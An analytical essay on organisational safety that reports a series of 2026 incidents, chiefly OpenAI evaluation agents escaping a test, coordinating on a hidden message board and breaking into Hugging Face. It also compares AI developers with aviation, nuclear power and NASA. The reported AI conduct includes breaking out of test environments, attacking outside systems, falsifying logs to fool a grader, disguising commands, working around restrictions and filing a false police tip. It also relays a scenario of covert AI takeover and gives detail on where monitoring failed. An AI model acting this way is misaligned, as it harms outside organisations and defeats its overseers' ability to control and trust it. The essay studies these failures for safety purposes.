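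Agents that should have been isolated from one another used the message board to exchange notes. They started it in mid-May, during training. OpenAI confirms that an internal team saw an agent using it around 26 May, but does not say what the team did with the information.

On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. On-call staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that the agents were using the message board and reaching into other parts of the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. Since they had most of the important facts, this was a failure of judgement more than of detection. They may have mistaken signs of a break-in for part of the exercise, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking.

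The agents then used one internal service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the gap they had found and told the vendor. This was a good response by the ordinary standards of computer security, but it did not address the agents' tendency to attack the company's software. OpenAI writes that the message board, and the significance of agents talking to one another, "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response, although on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier.

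Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next day. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would not have gone through one of the human layers, the release review.

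Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. The connection emerged only on 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen credentials that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

By then a second intrusion was under way inside OpenAI. An alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents gained wide access to OpenAI's research systems, including credentials for the security tool's sensors. These agents ran on a different internal model and got in using material left behind by agents in the earlier intrusion, which people had missed. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July, but it did not find and shut down the last active copy from the first model's family until 29 July.

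### Which failures shared a cause

Eight rows in a table look like eight separate layers, but several of the failures had the same origin.

The ignored warnings and the silence of 8 to 13 July both involved weak monitoring of research runs. OpenAI had long used AI to check its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had focused on internal coding work, not research runs. The two employees had complained about something close to this gap. When the executives turned them down, the gap remained and affected every later test.

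The people who answered the alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 7 July shared a misunderstanding. They were looking for security faults, and they found and fixed some, but OpenAI concedes that agents' behaviour can take forms that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". OpenAI now plans to name the teams that must join a response to misaligned behaviour and to clarify who may pause or end the activity. This implies that the authority to stop a test was less clear before July than an outsider might have assumed.

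The record directly supports release pressure as a cause only in the case of the employees' warnings, although it is the obvious candidate for a common cause. OpenAI hasn't explained why it resumed testing on 7 July after two days of repairs. A deadline may have contributed, or the responders may have believed they had solved the problem.

Other employees describe the same priorities. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, cites five people familiar with the matter who said that staff had raised concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and that some came to believe management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Former researcher Will DePue wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Most of these complaints concerned theft by outsiders,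 so they are evidence about the company's priorities, not about its ability to spot a misbehaving model. People who left or spoke anonymously may also be more critical than their colleagues.

OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme identifying risks and responding decisively. Another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but needs to improve faster, according to a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. AsiaOne reports that the company reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security in August.

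One incident can't show how strongly these layers depend on one another. If OpenAI's staff stopped 97 of 100 similar problems early, the public might hear only about the other three. As with the older disasters, a dated record of how the failures were connected is better evidence of dependence than the number of failures.

### How the company raised its own exposure

Several of OpenAI's choices increased the number of dangerous situations, which the exposure factor measures, so the agents didn't encounter these human layers at a fixed rate.

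OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and gave some of them far more room to reason than its customers get. It found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the message board. It also gave them tasks that may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

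The people who built the evaluation had not meant to include impossible tasks, and OpenAI ran it to learn what safeguards its models needed. Even so, a risk estimate based only on one trial of the model on a solvable problem would have missed most of what led to the attack. This is some evidence for the strong version of the claim that organizations raise risk. It doesn't give a value for the exposure factor, because OpenAI published no comparison with a smaller run on solvable tasks.

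Scale also made the agents harder to watch. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of these incidents, suggested that a developer running thousands of tasks at once could easily miss a small fraction of agents leaving each other notes.

### Safeguards that OpenAI had switched off

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran the test without several safeguards that protect its public products. That one decision removed filters on dangerous requests, instructions to stay within bounds, and a second AI model that reviews risky actions before they happen.

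Afterwards OpenAI ran that reviewing model on records of the incident, and in preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. When the models ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's coding product uses, their tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1 percent of its former level. OpenAI also calculated that its new monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

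These results suggest that the protections around public products are much stronger than those the agents faced in July. But the results come from the company itself, and its engineers knew what to look for when they improved the monitoring. On-call staff also received an alert 14 days before the break-in and let the test continue, so another alert one day before it might not have changed the outcome.

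OpenAI's new rule for responders may therefore matter more than the extra alerts. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. This reverses the burden of proof that Challenger's engineers faced, since someone has to show that it is safe to continue. The activity on 27 June was real, so the rule would have called for a pause if the monitors had rated it as serious.

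### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another independent AI safety organization, to study the incident. They spent six days on its premises. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first sightings in May and the second intrusion. Its own investigation and planned repairs were also out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text except the general terms of their work, although the researchers state that they noted any removal important to their conclusions.

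They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credit. They acknowledge that their work depends on good relations with AI companies and that they considered whether a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings.

The researchers were also limited by the amount of material. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They had no access to the research prototype behind 95 percent of the agents under investigation. Their understanding changed greatly on their last visit, when OpenAI gave them a fuller set of records. If the investigation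 had ended after the planned two days, they might have published a different account.

The restriction on subject matter is the most serious for a risk estimate. The outsiders studied what the agents did, so nearly everything known about the people comes from OpenAI or from employees who spoke to reporters. No independent party has established who approved the restart or what became of the May observation. Forlini (2026) also reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't publish the instructions it gave the agents.

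Public authorities acted later still. TechSpot reported that by early August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, and the White House had discussed voluntary security tests with AI companies. None of these officials had been in a position to stop the incident, though these steps may help prevent another.

### Layers that acted

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of its AI training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety, and that its largest planned training runs remained on hold. New monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing cost of some training.

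OpenAI said that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also concluded that its unreleased Astra model, which took no part in the attack, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, OpenAI had committed to pausing development at that level. If this commitment was the main reason OpenAI paused, the pause is good evidence that a company under heavy commercial pressure can keep to a rule it agreed to in advance. It would also mean that, without the rule, the break-in might not have led to a pause.

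The August measures didn't end the problem. In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for a second time, as Gioino (2026) reports in *We can't trust them completely*.

That same month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. This is one of the clearest known cases of a release review working as intended, because staff found a problem and the company gave up its launch date rather than release the model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the review delayed the product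 line by only weeks.

OpenAI held back a model that customers were about to use, but in July it had kept running hacking tests on an internal prototype through two alerts. An analyst might reasonably give considerable credit to its release review and much less to its oversight of internal models.

Anthropic's record is similarly uneven. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several occasions when people at Anthropic stopped work before any public incident forced them to. In February the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model was learning to game its tasks. In April it froze changes to its main training tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10 percent of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

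Yet this effort largely left out evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. In July Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during such tests. The company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the same weakness because it depends on responders recognising a real alarm.

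Anthropic reported further incidents on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Willison quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Unlike an additional monitor, this safeguard works even if nobody recognises that a model is misbehaving.

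In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

### Did the other companies fail in the same way?

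Google and Meta had incidents too, and the delays were often long.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, three companies hacked | May | End of July | 18 September |
| Anthropic, three organizations hacked | From April | Late July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Meta, one company hacked | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Early August |
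| Anthropic, false police tip | July | About two months later | October |

Some of these failures had the same source. Irregular, a testing contractor, ran evaluations for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and at each company at least one incident began with a test environment that was connected to the internet by mistake. If each company ran its own tests and had an independent 5 percent chance of making such a mistake in a year, the chance of all four making it in the same year would be about 6 in a million. If all four relied on one contractor with a 5 percent chance of making the mistake for everyone, the chance would be 5 percent. Hiring an outside specialist may well improve each company's tests, but it also exposes competitors to the same mistakes.

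The developers also shared the practice of removing safeguards when they test hacking ability, because testers learn little about what a model can do if it refuses to hack. The UK AI Security Institute did the same in tests from 25 to 28 July, and deliberately gave the models internet access. According to Willison, the institute found unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 attempts, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute is a government body with no product to release, so its similar mistake is evidence that commercial pressure is not the only explanation.

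The incidents differed enough that treating them as one failure repeated four times would exaggerate how alike the companies are. OpenAI's agents had to break out of a closed environment, whereas the contractor had left the other models' environments open. Google said that Gemini ended each intrusion once it determined that it had reached a real company, while Anthropic reports that Claude failed to stop in several cases. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributes the Google incident to human error.

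Slow detection was more consistent across the developers. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, as saying she was "taken aback by how long it took" OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to notice the incidents. Outsiders often noticed first. Hugging Face discovered its own break-in. In September, researchers outside OpenAI found that its agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation found traces of the agents on its own sites.

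One company's disclosure can also help another catch problems. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to check its past evaluations, where it found six runs involving break-ins. Without that disclosure, the April incident might have stayed hidden for longer. This protection depends on companies telling one another what went wrong. Google learned of its incidents at the end of July but decided that they did not require public disclosure, as The Irish Times reported in *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

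The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such cases systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. A complete log would also include the number of problems that people caught early, which is the figure analysts most need.

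### How observers changed their estimates

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, gave the most specific account of a changed view. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the AI cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. The figure describes how severe she judged the incident to be, not how likely she thinks a takeover is.

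She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. Instead, she found hundreds cooperating on projects that outlasted any single agent, and some agents risked failing their own task to help the others. The agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained commands the agents had successfully disguised.

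On 30 August Cotra explained how an AI takeover might happen. She thinks AI agents will probably be able, within six months (by about the end of February 2027), to set up and maintain a hidden, unauthorized operation inside an AI company. The agents might then bring in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gain influence as staff handed over more work. The takeover could come later, once governments and armed forces also depended on these systems.

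Cotra was surprised mostly by the agents, so her new view would raise even a stand-alone estimate. The company matters in her later steps, where people keep supplying computing power and delegating work to systems they can no longer check. She also worries that companies might cover up problems and that the next warning may be less clear.

Others drew conclusions about the institutions. Jackson and Ford wrote that governments, researchers and AI companies were all unprepared, and objected that the company responsible had chosen the investigators and decided what they saw. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that "we can't trust them completely" to report on the safety of their models, partly because published safety tests may not reflect how companies use the models internally. Anthropic said the incidents showed that better cybersecurity was even more urgent than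 it had believed. None of them gave probabilities from both before and after the summer, so their statements show which way their views moved but not how far.

The incidents can also be read more hopefully. They were the small, visible failures that optimists had predicted. In response, people corrected a good deal over a period of months, through pauses, new rules and a cancelled release, before anything catastrophic happened.

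The human layers did much worse on a scale of days. For a week, staff missed what the agents were doing, although the agents had not made it especially hard to notice. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, and Cotra agrees that they made no great effort to be sneaky. The agents did falsify records, but to fool an automated scoring system that they wrongly believed would check how they had reached their answers.

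## What does the record of older hazardous industries show?

The 2026 incidents span only a few months, too short a time to show whether organizations can run a dangerous technology safely for decades. Airlines, reactor operators and NASA have much longer records. Two groups of social scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether good management can prevent disasters in such industries or only postpone them.

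### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people manage them. These systems combine two properties, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define roughly as follows:

- **Interactive complexity** is the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in ways that nobody planned, and that operators can't see or can't immediately understand.
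- **Tight coupling** means that the parts depend so closely on one another that a change in one quickly affects the rest.

Complexity confuses operators, and tight coupling leaves them no time to work out what is happening. Small faults that people could contain in a looser system then spread. Perrow's main example was nuclear power, and he concluded that people shouldn't build complex, tightly coupled systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

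Perrow still held 25 years later that these accidents are inevitable even if an organization follows the best safety practices, according to *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, 2009).

But an analyst can't infer from "inevitable" how often disasters will happen. Any plant with the same chance of disaster every year would eventually have one if it ran forever. Over 40 years, though, a plant with a 1 in 100 chance each year has a 33 percent chance of at least one disaster, while a plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year has a 0.4 percent chance.

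Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic about engineering. He considered redundancy almost the only way to make a system safer, and he was right that extra parts add complexity, but engineers can also replace a hazardous material, simplify a design or loosen the connections between its parts. They don't have to foresee every accident, since lifeboats are useful whatever causes a ship to sink.

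### Organizations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to study organizations that had fewer accidents than Perrow's theory led them to expect. They chose US air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and two Navy aircraft carriers, and later added a nuclear plant. Researchers call these high-reliability organizations. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld later condensed the findings into five habits, which the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applied to AI:

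- People study every known failure and near miss, and worry that a lack of failures means they aren't looking hard enough.
- They distrust simple explanations, so they hire people with varied training and often review one another's work as adversaries.
- A small group always keeps track of what the system is actually doing.
- Teams practise dealing with surprises and improvising solutions.
- Decisions go to whoever has the relevant expertise, and anyone can halt operations.

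The carriers gave the clearest example of the last habit. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, found that even the lowest-ranking sailors on the flight deck had a duty to stop flights if they saw a danger, without asking a superior first, and faced no penalty if they turned out to be wrong. Almost the whole crew changed every 40 months, which the researchers thought helped because constant retraining kept people from becoming complacent.

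They also saw production pressure before any accident had happened. The Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea. The crew managed, but the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. This observation complements the case histories of Challenger and the 737 MAX, which investigators reconstructed after people had died.

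The sample has the opposite bias from a collection of disasters. Bourrier (2011) explains in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* that the group decided in advance which organizations were highly reliable and then studied how they worked. It had no less reliable organizations for comparison, so it couldn't tell whether those had the same habits. Roberts adds in *Organizing for Reliability* that the researchers studied units that weren't necessarily representative of the larger organizations they belonged to.

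The safety record is also less clear than it seems. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Those are totals, and they don't give a loss rate without the number of flights in each year. Dulac and colleagues note that accidents are more common in carrier landings than in many other hazardous activities.

Their more serious objection is that the Berkeley group studied fairly simple systems. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake before it matters. In peacetime a carrier can delay its flights in bad weather with little harm. People in these organizations also understood their technology almost completely. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, had over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, at least if any backup failed too, and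 NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force that let the Shuttle fly with unresolved problems. Rochlin and colleagues would dispute part of this, since they saw carrier operations as tightly coupled and under severe time pressure. But if Dulac and colleagues are right, the Berkeley findings hardly test Perrow's theory.

Hospitals provide a better comparison because some have adopted more of the five habits than others. Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, surveyed 25 children's hospitals and found no clear association between overall high-reliability scores and serious harm to patients. Hospitals that scored higher on safety culture had less harm, but that could be a coincidence because the study tested several scores on so few hospitals. The small sample also means the study could have missed a small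 benefit from the overall programme. Chassin and Loeb (2013), in *High-Reliability Health Care*, had earlier concluded that no hospital was consistently excellent throughout, despite widespread efforts.

### Sagan's test with nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan tested the two theories on US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose this case because it should have been easy for the high-reliability school to explain. The military had money, strict discipline and many backups, and it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war. If Perrow's theory held even there, it would probably hold more widely.

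Sagan went through military records and found near accidents that few people had known about. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban Missile Crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. A satellite had come over the horizon while someone was running a test tape that simulated such an attack. The error became clear only when the predicted explosion didn't happen.

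In January 1968 a B-52 bomber with four hydrogen bombs crashed a few miles from the US base at Thule, in Greenland. Its crew had been watching the base's early-warning radar so that, if the radar went silent, commanders could tell an attack from a broken cable. If the bomber had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once and might have concluded that an attack had begun.

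*Limits of safety*, a conference paper by Sagan, gives three reasons why such organizations can't become completely safe. Added safety devices often create hidden ways for several things to fail together. Tight coupling lets one failure quickly cause others. People protect their own unit's interests, which limits how much anyone learns from a near miss. Sagan judged that the evidence favoured Perrow's theory. In *A limit to safety*, Borrie (2014) later used the same theory to argue that the risks of nuclear alert and launch systems are built in.

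A supporter of the high-reliability school can fairly point out that somebody or something stopped the sequence in every one of these episodes. But dangerous situations arose repeatedly, and a short run of good outcomes is weak evidence of safety, as it was for the shuttle before Challenger. For example, twenty serious false alarms without a war would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a chance of war as high as 14 percent per alarm (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

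La Porte's published reply was more conciliatory. According to Bourrier, he denied in 1994 that the theories competed and presented his Berkeley group's work as a continuation of Perrow's. Perrow rejected this and suspected that the Berkeley researchers had grown too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively. The group could reply that Perrow and Sagan worked mainly from documents, while its own members had spent long periods watching people work.

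Other researchers have tried to reconcile the theories by considering how organizations change over time. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe an account in which an organization starts out reliable but over the years comes to treat deviations from its procedures as normal, until an emergency requires close coordination that its staff can no longer manage. The account is plausible, but it makes the high-reliability theory hard to disprove, because the theory's supporters can say after any accident that the organization had already stopped being highly reliable. An analyst who wants to lower an AI risk estimate needs to know before an accident whether an organization is still highly reliable, and accident rates are more useful for judging that than either theory.

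### Aviation

Airlines have the strongest record of improvement. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* cites Boeing's commercial jet data, which start in 1959. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, gives recent rates for jets and turboprops combined.

| Period | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|
| 1959 | more than 35 |
| 1969 | fewer than 5 |
| 2012–2016 | 0.29 (1 in 3.5 million) |
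| 2021–2025 | 0.18 (1 in 5.6 million) |

The two sets of data aren't strictly comparable, and jets made few flights in 1959, but differences in definition couldn't explain a fall this large. The risk to each passenger has fallen similarly. ScienceAlert's *Study ranks air safety records, and there's some good news* reports one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. MIT News' *Flying keeps getting safer* puts the improvement at about 39 times, with the risk roughly halving every decade.

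According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the fatal accident rate fell by 60 percent between the last two decades while departures rose by 22 percent, so the number of fatal accidents fell by about half (1.22 × 0.40 ≈ 0.49). Safer flying may have encouraged some of the extra traffic, but in the terms used for AI developers, protection improved faster than the exposure factor rose.

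Organizations don't explain the whole decline. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* calls the technology in each new generation of aircraft a key reason for it. Airbus sells those aircraft, but the claim is reasonable, and a risk estimate based on the aircraft alone would also have fallen.

Comparing airlines in the same year partly removes the effect of technology. In 2025, airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents of all kinds per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. The audit itself probably accounts for only part of this gap, because airlines that pass it may also be richer, operate from better airports and fly fewer turboprops, which had about four times as many accidents per flight as jets. Still, the gap is consistent with Reason's much larger one between the best and worst airlines in 1995, and it supports the view that organizations make a real difference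 to safety.

Even in aviation, the death count depends on how accidents are classified. Boeing's total of 67 deaths on board jets in 2025 excludes the crash of Air India Flight 171, because the international body that classifies accidents hadn't yet assigned it a category. IATA includes the crash, which killed 241 people on board. Adding those deaths would more than quadruple Boeing's total. Readers can see and correct for the difference because both organizations publish their definitions.

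### Nuclear power

Reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to learn their frequency by counting them, so analysts list the ways a plant could fail and estimate the probability of each. They usually add these into a core damage frequency, the chance per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) that the fuel overheats badly enough to melt or break apart.

The first large study of this kind was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. It included operators' errors, which it estimated using Swain's methods. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If the 1975 figure applied to all of them, we would expect about one core melt. The actual number depends on what counts as a core melt.

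| What counts | Number | Observed frequency | Chance of at least this many if the 1975 figure were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Reactors, with three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| US light-water reactors only: Three Mile Island | 1 in about 5,000 reactor-years | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |

A critic of the industry will prefer the second row, and could also count early and experimental reactors such as Fermi 1. A defender can object that the study examined two American plants, that Chernobyl's Soviet design had known weaknesses, and that operators have improved their plants after each accident. These points are all sensible, but they address different questions. The second row is right for someone who wants to know how many reactors melt down, but its 0.4 percent is misleading because the calculation treats the three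 Fukushima reactors as independent.

In March 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and a tsunami then flooded its emergency generators, so three reactors lost cooling for the same reason. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible at the site, far above the height the plant could withstand, but it hadn't built new defences by the time a wave of about that size arrived. An assessment of one reactor's pumps and valves would have missed both the shared hazard and the company's delay.

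In April 1986, the operators at Chernobyl made their reactor more dangerous by disabling several safety systems to complete a test. The reactor's design made the consequences much worse, so explaining the accident requires both the design and the operators' actions. The accident supports the strong version of the claim that organizations raise risk, at least in this case. It can't show the net effect of organizations across the industry, because there are no power reactors run without one to compare against.

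The industry's own 1975 figure looks too low by a factor of perhaps three to five, though chance could explain much of that. The larger mistake was overconfidence. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

### The Space Shuttle

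NASA's managers were off by much more. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, and in an appendix to its report he compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

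NASA flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles, or 1 in 68.

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | about 1 in a million |

The engineers' figure fits the record well, while the managers' figure was too low by a factor of about 1,500. They also disagreed about individual parts. Although everyone had access to much the same tests, Feynman heard estimates for the main engines of 1 in 300 from engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, 1 in 10,000 from the manufacturer's engineers and, again, 1 in 100,000 from management.

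A better estimate was available from outside the programme. A range safety officer who had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket launches told Feynman that about 1 in 25 had failed. Feynman thought that exceptional care might bring the figure for a mature rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. An analyst could have used that history to reject the managers' estimate before the first launch.

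NASA made the shuttle safer over 30 years, even though its managers had badly misjudged how high the risk was. In a retrospective analysis near the end of the programme, its own analysts put the risk at around 1 in 10 for the early flights and around 1 in 90 for the last ones. High-reliability researchers don't have to defend NASA, since Bourrier notes that the Berkeley group never counted it among its high-reliability organizations. But an outsider might have used NASA's safety staff, formal reviews and launch rules to justify a low estimate of the risk.

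These cases suggest giving some weight to what an organization achieves and much less to what its managers believe it has achieved, unless they have many comparable events to check their beliefs against. An airline that claimed a fatal accident rate a thousand times below the true one would soon face contrary evidence. NASA's managers could keep believing their estimate because the 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident were too few to test it.

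### What carries over to AI developers

Airlines' safety record depended on frequent feedback. Boeing counts 998 million jet departures and 645 fatal accidents since 1959. Investigators could study each accident, and pilots reported many smaller problems confidentially. AI developers also have huge numbers of sessions and, after 2026, plenty of minor incidents, but there is no public count of either. Nobody can calculate an AI equivalent of accidents per million flights if companies decide for themselves which incidents to disclose, as Google did. Even in aviation, publication isn't automatic. IATA found that governments had completed reports as international rules require for only 63 percent of accidents from 2019 to 2023.

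Feedback is also useful only while the technology it describes remains in use. The high-reliability organizations had years to learn how their stable equipment worked, and air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years when Dulac and colleagues wrote. AI developers replace their models every few months, sometimes faster than they can review them. Some lessons will carry over to new models, such as closing a test environment's connection to the internet, but lessons about how a model behaves when it detects no sign of monitoring may no longer apply after the next training run. Of the four conditions considered here, stable technology is probably the one that AI developers are furthest from meeting.

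Airlines and reactor operators also answer to regulators who can stop them. In the United States, the FAA certifies each type of aircraft and can ground it, and the NRC licenses each reactor. Bourrier considers outside pressure part of the original definition of a high-reliability organization, because society had to insist that it never fail. California's frontier AI law instead requires companies to report serious incidents, which helps people learn afterwards, but the law doesn't make developers prove that a model is safe before using it. The FAA's dependence on Boeing during the 737 MAX certification shows that having a regulator isn't enough either.

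In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj (2026) thinks AI companies could regulate themselves without waiting for governments, and offers nuclear power as the model. He calls the companies hostages of one another, because a reckless one puts pressure on the rest and one disaster could discredit them all. American reactor owners reached a similar conclusion after Three Mile Island and founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member and reports the results to that member's chief executive.

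The comparison is helpful, but American electricity companies competed less than AI companies do. In 1979 most were regional monopolies, so a company lost little by showing a distant plant how to avoid an accident. AI companies sell to the same customers, and describing a model's failures may reveal how the company trains it. The plant owners could also rely on the NRC for support if a member refused to improve. AI companies could still share reports on escaped agents or faulty test environments, which would reveal less valuable commercial secrets.

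In 2018 Dietterich drew a stricter lesson, that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it can't become a high-reliability organization. Police in South Wales had used face recognition at 15 public events, where it correctly identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and gave 2,451 false alarms. He thought a careful team could handle that by checking each alarm, but a lone officer with a body camera, facing someone who might be armed, could not. Whether the people who receive an alert have the time and authority to deal with it is still a good test for an AI developer. According to OpenAI, this was a problem in June and July.

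He also proposed that AI systems watch their human teams for overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to halt operations. This proposal has aged less well. It makes sense if the main danger is human error magnified by a faulty tool, which was his concern in 2018. But it would give a system that works against its operators detailed knowledge of their weaknesses and some control over their work.

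Perrow's two properties are still useful for finding which parts of an AI developer's work to change. Williams and Yampolskiy expect AI to cause more normal accidents because it makes systems harder for operators to understand. The Hugging Face attack partly fits Perrow's model. Nobody at OpenAI had planned for hundreds of agents to cooperate through a message board, a clear case of interactive complexity. But the coupling was loose enough for people to intervene, since they had alerts two weeks before the break-in. A developer can keep the coupling loose by separating agents' networks, limiting what each agent can reach and expanding their use in stages, much as air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. These restrictions will slow the agents down, so developers under production pressure will tend to remove them.

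Finally, aviation became safe through hundreds of fatal accidents, after each of which investigators, competitors and passengers could demand changes. The managers of nuclear arsenals can't learn from an accidental war in that way, so they have to rely on near misses, which they may prefer to keep secret. AI developers face both situations. A company could correct its mistakes after an agent escapes for a week, but not after a permanent loss of control. The airlines' accident rate is therefore a fair guide only to how quickly people might reduce the smaller failures.

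## How can a risk model include the organization without assuming the answer?

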